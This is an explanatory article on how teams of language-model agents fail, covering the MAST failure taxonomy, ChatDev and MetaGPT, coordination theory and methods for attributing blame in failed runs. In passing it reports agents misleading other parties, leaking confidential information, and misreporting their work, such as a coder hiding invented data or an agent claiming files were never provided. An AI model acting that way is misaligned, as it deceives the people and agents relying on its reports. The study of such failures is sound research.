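# How teams of language-model agents fail, and how their failures compare with those of human organizations

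## What is a team of language-model agents?

A team of language-model agents is a group of two or more programs, each running on a large language model, that work together on one task by dividing it, passing results to one another and checking one another's output. Researchers call such a group a multi-agent system. Developers have built agent teams to write software, help find new drugs, run scientific simulations and serve as general-purpose assistants. These teams often fail, and since 2025 researchers have catalogued their failures. Many resemble those described in accident reports, such as a detail that never reached the next person or a check that two people each left to the other. How closely the teams' failures resemble human ones depends largely on what an agent is and what information it has when it acts.

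### Agents, tools and context

A language model takes in text and continues it. It keeps nothing between calls, so *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes bare models as stateless. Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software that supplies what it lacks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its initial instructions, the record of its conversation so far, and its ability to act on its surroundings, for instance through tools.

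A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format, for example to run code, open a file, or search the web. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. The model then continues from the longer record, and the cycle repeats until the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit.

A model's context is all the text it reads in a given call (instructions, record, tool results). An agent can use only what is in its context, what it can look up with a tool, and the general knowledge the model gained in training. People at work are similarly limited, but they also overhear things, remember last month's project and notice a colleague frowning.

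### A planner, a coder and a tester

Suppose a shopkeeper wants a program that reads a file of sales and prints each month's total, and mentions that the dates in the file put the day before the month. A developer has set up planner, coder and tester agents for such requests. An orchestrator divides the work, assigns the parts and collects the results. Here the orchestrator is a few lines of ordinary code, but in many teams it is also an agent.

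The orchestrator sends the request to the planner, which writes a plan: open the file, read the date and amount of each sale, add up the amounts by month, and print the totals. The orchestrator passes the plan to the coder. The coder writes the program, uses a tool to run it once to check that it starts, and returns it. The tester receives the plan and the program, makes up a small file of sales, runs the program on it, and compares the printed totals with the correct ones. A handoff occurs each time a task, a result or a state of work passes from one agent to another. The trace of a run is the recorded sequence of all its messages and actions. For a job this small, the trace might fill a few pages. The traces Cemri and colleagues used to develop their list of failures averaged over 15,000 lines.

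Suppose the plan leaves out the remark about the dates. The coder has the plan in its context but not the shopkeeper's message, so it writes code that reads dates with the month first, and a sale on 3 April, entered as 03/04, is counted in March. The tester has the same plan, makes up a test file with the month first, and reports that everything works. Nothing in the coder's or the tester's context would reveal the mistake. The planner has the shopkeeper's message, which would reveal it, but in this team no agent sends messages back to the planner.

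### Four arrangements, and what each agent sees

That example is an assembly line, in which each agent works on the output of the agent before it. Contexts stay short, and the order of events is easy to trace afterwards. But anything one agent omits is missing for all later agents, unless the orchestrator also forwards the original request.

In a star, every message goes through a central orchestrator. If the planner were the orchestrator, it would send tasks to the coder and the tester and receive their results, and those two would never read each other's messages. The orchestrator has the widest view of any agent in the team, but it usually receives results rather than the work behind them. For example, a coder that replaced a missing file with invented data may report only that the program runs.

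A hierarchy is a star in which the agents around the center each lead a star of their own. For a larger order, the planner might assign the sales program to one lead agent and a stock-keeping program to another, each with its own coder and tester. The planner then reads the leads' summaries of what their coders and testers reported, and a coder under one lead doesn't see any of the work done under the other.

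In a debate among equals, no agent is in charge. Several agents answer the same question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The team delivers whatever they agree on or what most of them chose. Little is hidden from any agent, but the answers are independent only in the first round, because after that each agent has the others' opinions in its context.

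Real systems mix these forms, and Qi and colleagues sort them into centralized, distributed and hybrid. Developers can choose what each agent sees separately from who directs it. For example, a developer can give an assembly line a shared folder that every agent may read. The coder could then look up the shopkeeper's own words, if something in its instructions prompts it to.

### Why people build teams

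The plainest reason to use a team is speed, since two coding agents can write two unrelated programs at the same time. Another is specialization, since a developer can give the testing agent different instructions, different tools and even a different model from the coding agent's. Qi and colleagues argue that when one agent has many jobs, the instructions for one job interfere with those for another, and all of them have to share the limited space in one context.

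Separate contexts are useful because the tester does not have to read the coder's twenty abandoned drafts. Agents can also check each other's work. An agent that did not write the program may catch what its author missed, but only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and two agents running on the same model may well make the same ones. Cemri and colleagues give much the same reasons for using teams, and add that the gains on popular benchmarks are often minimal.

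The benefits and the failures both come, at least in part, from the separation between agents. In this example, it kept the coder's context short but also left out the date format.

### The software company as a template

The early systems were deliberately modeled on human firms. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, became standard objects of study. Both date from 2023 and are no longer current.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, modelled a small software company with a chief executive officer (CEO), a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on ChatDev, counts seven roles, including a chief product officer and a designer. Each role is simply text, and *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reproduces the CEO's prompt, which opens "You are Chief Executive Officer" and lists the CEO's duties, including high-level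 decisions about policy and strategy.

ChatDev follows the waterfall model of software development, in which design, coding and testing come one after another. Its developers split these phases into five subtasks and gave each subtask to a pair of agents. One agent instructs and the other proposes solutions until they agree, two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or they have gone ten rounds. Within a phase, both agents have the whole dialogue in context, but only the agreed solutions pass to the next phase. Qian and colleagues chose this design because models at the time could hold only limited text and because they wanted to avoid overloading later agents with information. As a result, if the CTO voices a doubt during design that is left out of the agreed solution, the tester has no access to it.

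The role texts mattered a good deal. Qian and colleagues scored each program for completeness (no placeholder code left in it), for whether it ran, and for the similarity of its code to the request, then multiplied the three scores into one measure of quality. Deleting the roles from all the prompts lowered quality from 0.395 to 0.221, and the share of programs that ran from 88% to 58%. A programmer agent told to prefer graphical interfaces built them, while one without a role wrote bare command-line programs. The measure is crude, since a program can be complete, run, resemble the request and still add up the wrong months. But the drop suggests that a role in a prompt changes what the model produces, even though every role uses the same model (here GPT-3.5).

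*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gives its agents a firm's standard operating procedures as well as its job titles. These fixed routines, written into the agents' prompts, specify who produces what and in which form. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect turns that into a system design with file lists and interface definitions, a project manager distributes the tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. The agents exchange documents and diagrams in prescribed formats instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues wanted to rule out idle talk, such as an architect asking a product manager about lunch, and they compare free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message is distorted after several retellings.

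In MetaGPT, all documents go into a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs, and starts only when everything it depends on has arrived. The architect, for example, reads the requirements and mostly ignores what comes from quality assurance. In early versions, errors got past the review stage, so Hong and colleagues had the engineer run tests on its own code and repair it, with up to three retries. This raised the pass rate on MBPP, a set of 427 short Python exercises, by 5.4 percentage points. With GPT-4, the finished system solved 87.7% of the exercises at the first attempt. Exercises this short are weak evidence of whether five roles can coordinate on a large program.

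It is still unsettled which design is better. Hong and colleagues report that MetaGPT produced more coherent software than earlier chat-based teams on seven tasks from their own set. But Qian and colleagues, using their own tasks and measure, scored MetaGPT at 0.152 and ChatDev at 0.395.

### Coordination as the management of dependencies

Organization theorists had long had a term for what these designs were trying to do, which was coordination. In 1994, Malone and Crowston defined it in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* as "managing dependencies between activities". If no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. They meant the definition to cover people, computers and even ant colonies, but acknowledged that incentives, motives and emotions matter far more in human systems than in programs.

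The most important dependency for handoffs is between a producer and a consumer, where one activity makes something that another uses. Malone and Crowston divide it into three requirements: the producer must finish before the consumer starts (prerequisite), the product must get from one to the other (transfer), and the consumer must be able to use what arrives (usability). MetaGPT addresses all three by having agents wait for the documents they need, moving the documents through a message pool, and prescribing formats that make them readable. The shopkeeper's program failed on usability because the plan, though it arrived on time and intact, lacked a fact that the coder needed.

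James D. Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) gives a second set of terms for how tightly two units depend on each other. In Victor and Blackburn's summary (*Interdependence*, 1987), interdependence is pooled when no work flows between the units and each contributes separately to the whole. For example, if one coder writes the sales program and another writes the stock program, neither needs the other's output, but the shopkeeper's order is incomplete without both. Interdependence is sequential (Victor and Blackburn write "serial") when one unit's output is the next one's input, as when work passes from planner to coder to tester. It is reciprocal when work goes back and forth, as when the tester returns a failed program to the coder, who repairs it and sends it back to be tested again.

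Thompson also distinguished three ways to coordinate, which Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, list as standardization, plan and mutual adjustment. Pooled work needs only common rules, such as one file format for both coders. Sequential work needs a plan that fixes the order. Reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which each side changes what it does in response to the other, and this takes the most communication. *Managing interdependencies in globally-distributed software development* applies the scheme to human programmers who work far apart. In these terms, ChatDev uses mutual adjustment within a phase and a plan between phases. MetaGPT relies almost entirely on plans and standards, and allows a loop only where the engineer tests its own code.

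Victor and Blackburn object that Thompson's scheme ranks the kinds of interdependence without measuring them, so it cannot be used to tell whether three pooled relations amount to more or less than one reciprocal relation. A ranking is still enough to identify a poor design. Thompson expected sensible organizations to keep reciprocally dependent jobs inside one group where they could. A star separates the coder from the tester, whose jobs are reciprocally dependent, by sending the busiest exchange in the team through a third party.

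Central control still has advantages. Malone and Crowston report on mathematical models of task assignment in which centralized schemes needed less coordination than decentralized markets but suffered more when a processor failed. Those models concern processors that stop working. An orchestrator that misreads the task and keeps working is a different and probably worse problem, because every agent downstream then receives the wrong instructions.

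### Why accident reports are useful for comparison

After a plane crash, an explosion or a death in hospital, an official body or the organization itself may open an accident investigation to establish what happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Investigators draw on recordings, logs, documents and interviews. Their reports are useful here because they reconstruct who knew what and when, such as which engineer had seen the warning and what the morning shift believed when it opened the valve. A trace allows the same reconstruction for an agent team, and Cemri and colleagues built their catalogue of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by reading traces in this way. If the developers saved each agent's full context, the record is more complete than a human one because it contains all the text the agent was given, though it does not show why the model produced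 a particular output from that text.

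## What failures have researchers catalogued, and how often does each occur?

MAST lists 14 ways an agent team can fail and gives each one's share of all the failures its annotators marked. Later papers often quote these shares, sometimes from a version that Cemri and colleagues have since replaced. Readers can also easily misread the shares if they don't know how the researchers collected and labelled the traces.

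### From traces to a list of failures

Cemri and colleagues began with over 150 traces from five systems, more than 30 from each. ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs such as chess and Sudoku games. HyperAgent, in which a planner directs three specialist agents, repaired bugs in existing software. In AppWorld, a supervisor sent tasks to agents that each operated one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. Agents built with AG2, a general toolkit for creating agent teams, solved school mathematics problems. The researchers chose tasks that suited each system's intended use and avoided artificially hard ones.

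The researchers started without a list of failures and used grounded theory, a method from the 1960s in which categories come from the material itself. The annotators read the traces, labeled each thing that went wrong, and compared every new label with the earlier ones until further traces revealed no new kinds of failure. This took each annotator over 20 hours. They then grouped the labels into a first list of failure modes.

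A list like this is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. To test that, three annotators separately labelled the same five traces, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If two annotators read 100 traces and each marks a certain failure in 20 at random, they will still agree on about 68 traces (4 that both marked and 64 that neither did). Kappa is 0.25 if they actually agree on 76 traces and 0.81 if they agree on 94.

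Agreement between the annotators was 0.24 in the first round. They discussed their differences and rewrote the list, splitting some failure modes, merging others and dropping a few. Agreement was then 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of those last two rounds, so it is based on ten traces labelled by three people who had just agreed on the definitions. Agreement was 0.79 in a harder test, which applied the unchanged definitions to traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems not used to build the list.

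Because the traces are long, OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the rest, prompted with the definitions and some worked examples. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.77, or 0.58 without the examples. Cemri and colleagues extended the data to 1,642 traces from seven systems in the October 2025 version, so the current shares depend heavily on o1's labels.

The AI annotator was 94% accurate, but an annotator that marked nothing would have been right nearly 80% of the time, because most of the 14 failures are absent from most traces. The AI annotator found 77% of the failures that humans had marked, and about one in six of its own marks was wrong. These mistakes hardly affect the estimate for a failure mode that makes up 15% of the total, but for a mode below 2%, they could outnumber the real cases.

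### The 14 failure modes

MAST sorts the failure modes into three categories by where the failure is thought to originate: the design of the system and its instructions, coordination between agents, or checking of the result. The table gives the shares from October 2025 beside those from April 2025, which are still in circulation.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | October 2025 | April 2025 |
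|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| Design | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role, for instance by doing another agent's job | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Design | Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo a step that they have already completed | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Design | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of an agent's context, and it carries on from an earlier point | 2.8% | 3.3% |
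| Design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognize when they should stop, and continue | 12.4% | 9.8% |
| Coordination | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again without reason, and progress is lost | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Coordination | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete information and proceeds without asking | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Coordination | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% | 7.2% |
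| Coordination | Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and does not pass it on | 0.85% | 1.7% |
| Coordination | Ignored other agent's input | An agent receives information or advice from another and disregards it | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Coordination | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes a different one | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Checking | Premature termination | The team stops before it has met the goal or exchanged the necessary information | 6.2% | 7.8% |
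| Checking | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check covers only part of it | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Checking | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but passes something wrong | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In this list, "withholding" covers leaving out a fact, whether or not the agent meant to conceal it.

In one example of a disobeyed task, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game, in which players guess a five-letter word that changes daily. ChatDev wrote a game with a small fixed list of words. When they specified that the game must not have a fixed word bank, ChatDev wrote one again, along with new bugs. The researchers blame the way the system interprets requests. That may be right, but the example doesn't include a test of a single agent on the same model, which might have made the same mistake.

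Several of the modes are hard to tell apart. For example, the shopkeeper's program read the dates the wrong way round because the planner had left out a remark. One annotator might record this as the planner withholding information, and another as the team disobeying the task. The tester's check was also arguably incomplete, and perhaps the coder should have asked which date format the file used. Cemri and colleagues try to settle such cases by attributing a failure to its origin and not only to the check that missed it, but they acknowledge that different causes can look the same in a trace.

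In the researchers' own data, correlations between failure modes with similar symptoms reach 0.63, where 0 would mean that two modes occur independently and 1 that they always occur together. The researchers warn that an automated annotator may confuse such modes. The three broad categories overlap much less, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.32.

### Four versions

The list changed several times within a year. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, a workshop paper by Pan, Cemri and colleagues (2025), listed 18 failure modes in four categories, one of which was "organizational breakdowns". By March 2025 the same group had reduced these to 14 modes in three categories. A diagram in the March version still shows an intermediate list that includes inefficient sequential execution and disruptive backtracking. The final list, MAST, deliberately leaves out inefficiency. In one AppWorld trace, the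 orchestrator and the Spotify agent took ten rounds to fetch ten songs that a single request could have returned. Cemri and colleagues report that such inefficiency can multiply cost and running time tenfold or more.

| Version | Material | Modes | Design | Coordination | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper, 2025 | over 150 tasks | 18 | – | – | – |
| March 2025 | 151 traces | 14 | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
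| April 2025 | over 200 traces | 14 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% |
| October 2025 | 1,642 traces | 14 | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% |

The share of checking failures fell by ten percentage points between the March and April versions, although the 14 modes stayed the same. This is probably because the April version added two systems, which changed the mix of traces. Each system failed differently. AppWorld often stopped too early, OpenManus repeated steps, and HyperAgent both repeated steps and approved wrong results. The overall shares therefore depend on how many traces each system contributed, and a developer with a different system can expect different shares.

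In June 2026, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gave the April shares as MAST's findings, although they had since been revised. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks at the points where agents hand over work, omits the share of each failure mode because the figures differ between revisions.

The shares are percentages of all failure labels, not of runs, and one run can have several labels. The April percentages are all consistent with a total of 601 labels, or about three per run. Step repetition's 17% share would then be 103 labels. If annotators marked it at most once per run, it occurred in about half of the runs, roughly three times as often as 17% would suggest if read as a percentage of runs.

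By the same arithmetic, the smallest shares rest on only a few labels. In April, "disobey role specification" had three labels and "ignored other agent's input" had one. The share of ignored input rose elevenfold by October, but this increase means almost nothing because it starts from a single case.

### How much of this is a failure of teamwork?

MAST's categories can separate similar failures. Loss of conversation history, for example, is in the design category, while conversation reset is under coordination, though both deprive an agent of something it had been told. Regrouping the October shares by what breaks down shows more clearly how often each kind of failure occurs.

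Five modes involve missing or unused information: lost history, resets, unasked questions, withheld information and ignored input. Together they make up about 15% of the labels. Agents disobeying their roles account for another 1.5%, and missing or wrong verification for about 17%. These failures, which most resemble the breakdowns in accident reports, make up roughly a third of all labels.

Four other modes make up about 53%: repeated steps, disobeyed task instructions, reasoning that doesn't match the action, and not knowing when to stop. Drifting off the task and stopping too early make up the remaining 14% or so. A lone agent can fail in all six of these ways. In the April figures, the share for the four modes is similar (52%), but the information failures are higher, at 19%, and the verification failures are lower, at 13%.

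Teamwork can still contribute to the 53% of failures that a lone agent could also produce. Cemri and colleagues trace repeated steps partly to rigid turn-taking rules, which a lone agent doesn't have. Two agents can also keep replying to each other after their conversation should have ended. And when a constraint is lost in a handoff, the failure shows up as an agent disobeying the task, as in the shopkeeper's program. Finding out how much of the 53% a lone agent would produce requires a single-agent baseline, which labelled team traces cannot supply.

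The list also omits some teamwork failures. "Disobey role specification" covers an agent that steps outside its role, but not a task that two agents each left to the other. An annotator would have to record that failure by its consequence, perhaps as missing verification, so the 1.5% figure is a poor guide to how common role confusion is. MAST also has no mode for a group whose members give up a correct answer because the majority disagrees.

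### Frequent failures and harmful ones

Cemri and colleagues suggest that developers use the breakdown to find their most frequent failures and concentrate on those. This is a sensible first step, but a frequent failure may do little damage. Step repetition, for example, includes both a team opening the same file twice, which wastes a few seconds, and a team repeating a step until it runs out of turns, which loses the whole task.

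Information withholding is among the rarest failure modes, but in one case in the data it caused the task to fail. An AppWorld supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent had looked up the app's documentation, which gave the account's phone number as the username, but it tried the email address anyway, and the app rejected it. The agent then told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the right ones, without mentioning the phone number. The supervisor did not ask what kind of username the app expected, and the logins kept failing.

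A better measure of harm is how much more often a failure appears in unsuccessful runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) made this comparison after applying MAST to traces from three newer models. Incorrect verification separated the two groups most clearly:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
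| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs contained a faulty check, so a label does not mean that the failure decided the outcome. Part of the association is also to be expected, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually skipped the final check or got it wrong, and an annotator who knows the outcome will look for that. Still, the gap is wide for all three models, which suggests that wrong verification deserves more attention than its 9% share implies. The overall shares that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives for its own traces match MAST's October figures, so they are not an independent count.

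### How often the systems failed altogether

Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the team did not achieve the task's goal. By that standard, failure rates in the April version of their paper ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The March version gives different figures for some of the same systems.

| System | Task set | Failed, March 2025 | Failed, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Test-C (tasks across several apps) | 86.7% | 86.7% |
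| HyperAgent | SWE-Bench Lite (software bugs) | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| ChatDev | ProgramDev (small programs) | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| MetaGPT | ProgramDev (small programs) | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Magentic-One | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | – | 62.0% |
| AG2 | GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 15.2% | – |
| AG2 | OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | – | 41.0% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the systems, as Cemri and colleagues point out, because the tasks differ so much. AG2, for example, failed nearly three times as often on olympiad problems as on school ones. Results were unstable even on a single task set. On ProgramDev, MetaGPT failed less than half as often as ChatDev in March, but a month later their failure rates were within seven percentage points of each other.

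The rates are also out of date. The teams ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and the models in the full collection date from 2023 to early 2025. All the systems were open-source frameworks, so the data include no commercial product whose developers had spent months fixing the most common faults. The definitions are less dated than the percentages, because an agent running on any model can still fail to ask a question. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all 14 modes, but testing that would require runs on newer models.

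### What other catalogues add

No standard classification has emerged. Qi and colleagues sort failures by the part of the system involved, by the stage of the run, and by the failure's place in a chain of causes. Other researchers have catalogued failures that MAST leaves out or groups under a broader failure mode.

One such failure is output in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for running many team designs under the same conditions, includes AgentVerse, which starts by having a model recruit the team. The model must list a set number of agents in a prescribed format, and if it gets the format wrong, the run produces no answer. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, format errors accounted for about 22% of failures on one benchmark and more than half on two others. The researchers examined this case because it was an outlier, so the figures show how bad the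 problem can get but are a poor guide to what is typical. MAST has no separate mode for format errors.

Records from systems in commercial use show different kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a collection of 63 incidents in which agents overran their text limits, exhausted their budgets, looped without end or retried a failed request indefinitely. It also lists practitioners' catalogues, which include scheduled jobs that did not run, requests that timed out, and agents that wrote conflicting data to the same store. Many of these faults are in the ordinary software around the model. MAST's annotators looked for reasons a team got its task wrong, so someone who has to keep a service running would need both kinds of list.

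The most direct successor to MAST is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026), which studies agents that work for different people or organizations, such as a buyer's agent that negotiates with a seller's. The researchers collected more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment with private documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by message. The agents shared a goal in some scenarios and had partly or wholly opposed interests in others.

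The researchers first tagged events in the traces automatically, then read and labelled them much as MAST's annotators had. They also compared agents' claims with the contents of their environments. If an agent reported that it had no access to a file, the logs could show whether that was true. The messages alone would not have been enough to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

The resulting list has 20 failure modes in four categories, which cover finding and using other agents, maintaining an accurate shared understanding, verifying what others claim, and staying within the limits set by the agent's own client. Some closely resemble MAST's modes. For example, submitting work before the other agents have replied is a form of premature termination, and it became more common as teams grew. Others, such as leaking confidential information or misleading the other side, have no real counterpart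 in MAST.

One of the most common patterns was that the lead agent contacted no other agents. It had a directory of them, but whether it wrote to them depended largely on whether the task description mentioned that another agent held a missing document. In one legal case, an agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report and a data file because they had not been provided, but both were held by agents it had never contacted. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

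These results cannot be used to revise MAST's percentages, because Shekkizhar and colleagues excluded general model errors, which may account for more than half of MAST's labels, and built every scenario so that no agent could finish alone. That design makes communication failures far more likely to appear, but it also gives a reason to doubt MAST's low figures for withheld information and ignored input. A single agent could have written a Sudoku program or solved a school mathematics problem, so in many of MAST's runs it may not have mattered if a fact failed to reach another agent.

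## How do investigators decide what caused a failure?

A failure label records that something went wrong in a run. Calling that error the cause implies that the run would have succeeded without it, but a trace doesn't show what would have happened. In the shopkeeper's program, a different choice by the planner, the coder, the tester or the developer who designed the team might have prevented the mistake. Accident investigators also have to choose among several possible causes, and in both fields people who read the same record often disagree.

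### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a task that can be scored, which is to name the agent responsible for a failed run and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly from the correction, would have made the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. In the shopkeeper's program, the error that counts is the planner's omission.

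The Who&When dataset has 184 failures from 127 agent teams. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for a particular question, and people built the other, Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those by discussion. They did not correct the steps they blamed and run the teams again, so the labels are expert opinions about what a correction would have changed.

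Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to AI judges, language models prompted to assess another system's work. In one method, the judge saw the whole log at once. In another, it saw one step at a time and stopped at the first step it called a mistake. In the third, it was asked which half of the log contained the error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step was left. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of team and over runs with and without the correct answer in the judge's prompt.

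| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, come from different methods, and no method was good at both tasks. Guessing the step does fairly well for the algorithm-built teams because they took at most ten steps. On Magentic-One's longer runs, guessing was right 4% of the time and the best method was right 9% of the time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on logs of more than 90 steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to reason at length, were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

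The judges were more useful over many failures than on any single one. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault in Magentic-One. A developer could therefore use them to decide which agent to work on first, but not to explain a particular failure.

### Missing inputs and disputed answers

The judges may have done badly because they lacked evidence. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. For example, if a coder's program reads dates in the wrong format, the log may not show whether anyone had told the coder the right one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed for this reason.

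TraceElephant is a set of 220 failures that includes each agent's full input at every step. These fuller records clearly help the judge, but it still gets the step wrong in most cases. With the full records and the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With the agents' outputs alone, it named the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%.

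The judge's accuracy depended on where in the run the error occurred. In Magentic-One, it found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors occurred early, where the judge was least accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error is hard to recognize because nothing visibly breaks until much later.

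The benchmarks also define the right answer differently. TraceElephant's annotators blamed the step at which failure became inevitable, but if a later agent was explicitly responsible for catching a mistake and missed it, they blamed that agent. Suppose the tester had received the shopkeeper's message and still approved the program. The planner would be at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition, and the tester under TraceElephant's. Both definitions are reasonable, but a judge that gave the same answer on both benchmarks would be marked wrong on one of them.

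In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that each failure has a single correct explanation. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts often had different ideas of how the work should have gone. An expert who expected the team to search the web first would fault an agent for starting with code, while another would see nothing wrong. Some of the disagreement may only mean that one expert marked steps more freely than another.

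The researchers then ran each AI judge three times on every log, ranked the steps by how often the judge chose them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's runs, where a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter runs of algorithm-built teams, it scored 0.79, and a random ranking scored 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated the judges' accuracy. They are probably right, but a ranking score gives partial credit, so it can't be used to measure by how much. With a score of 0.44, the judge may also still make many errors on long runs.

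AI judges disagree with one another too. In *MAESTRO*, a suite for testing agent teams, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several judges the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure. The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but not on the kind of failure. When one team apologized that its tools could not answer the question, one judge classed the response as an empty answer and another as a factual error. *MAESTRO* doesn't give a rate of agreement, so we can't tell how common such disagreements are.

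Judges that read the record of a run only afterwards can also miss failures in the software. One team of agents in *MAESTRO* kept reviewing a correct answer and never delivered it. A judge could mistake this for success because the answer appeared in the record. About 75% of the failures that Ma and colleagues recorded produced no error message, so someone had to read the output to notice them.

More recent models still disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), all four judges named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, although at least two were within one step of each other in 56. The two GPT-6 judges mostly agreed with each other and tended to pick early steps, while GPT-5.5 and o3 tended to pick later ones and more often found no mistake. Agreement between two closely related models is therefore weak evidence that they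 are right. Judges also disagree on the simpler question of whether a conversation succeeded. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, split two against two in 27% of cases.

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers that a judge model computes internally as it reads each step. These numbers only weakly separated the steps that caused a failure from the rest, so they had to train another model to distinguish them.

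### Running it again with one thing changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even the most careful reading of a finished trace cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They call for an experiment in which the investigator stops the run at a chosen point, saves the state of the whole system, changes only the suspected item in what the agent has been told, and lets the agent continue. For the shopkeeper's program, the investigator would put the remark about the dates back into the plan and see whether the coder now wrote the right program. Because a model can produce different outputs from the same text, the investigator usually needs many continuations with the change and many without it.

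Several tools do part of this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) re-runs a suspected step repeatedly and measures how much the outcomes change, but its validation used only synthetic cases. Chen and colleagues let their judge check its hypotheses by re-running the team, which raised its accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. For Who&When Pro, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, researchers replayed the start of each run exactly and then inserted one error, producing 12,326 labels with known causes. Inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make themselves.

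Re-running a failure is also weaker evidence if the restored system differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the fault. The test used a fixed program in place of the agent, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change a language model's behavior.

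### From the last error to the conditions behind it

Accident investigators can test a valve or put a crew in a simulator, but they cannot rerun the events that led to an accident with one thing changed. They therefore rely heavily on argument, and since the 1980s much of that argument has been about how far back to look for causes.

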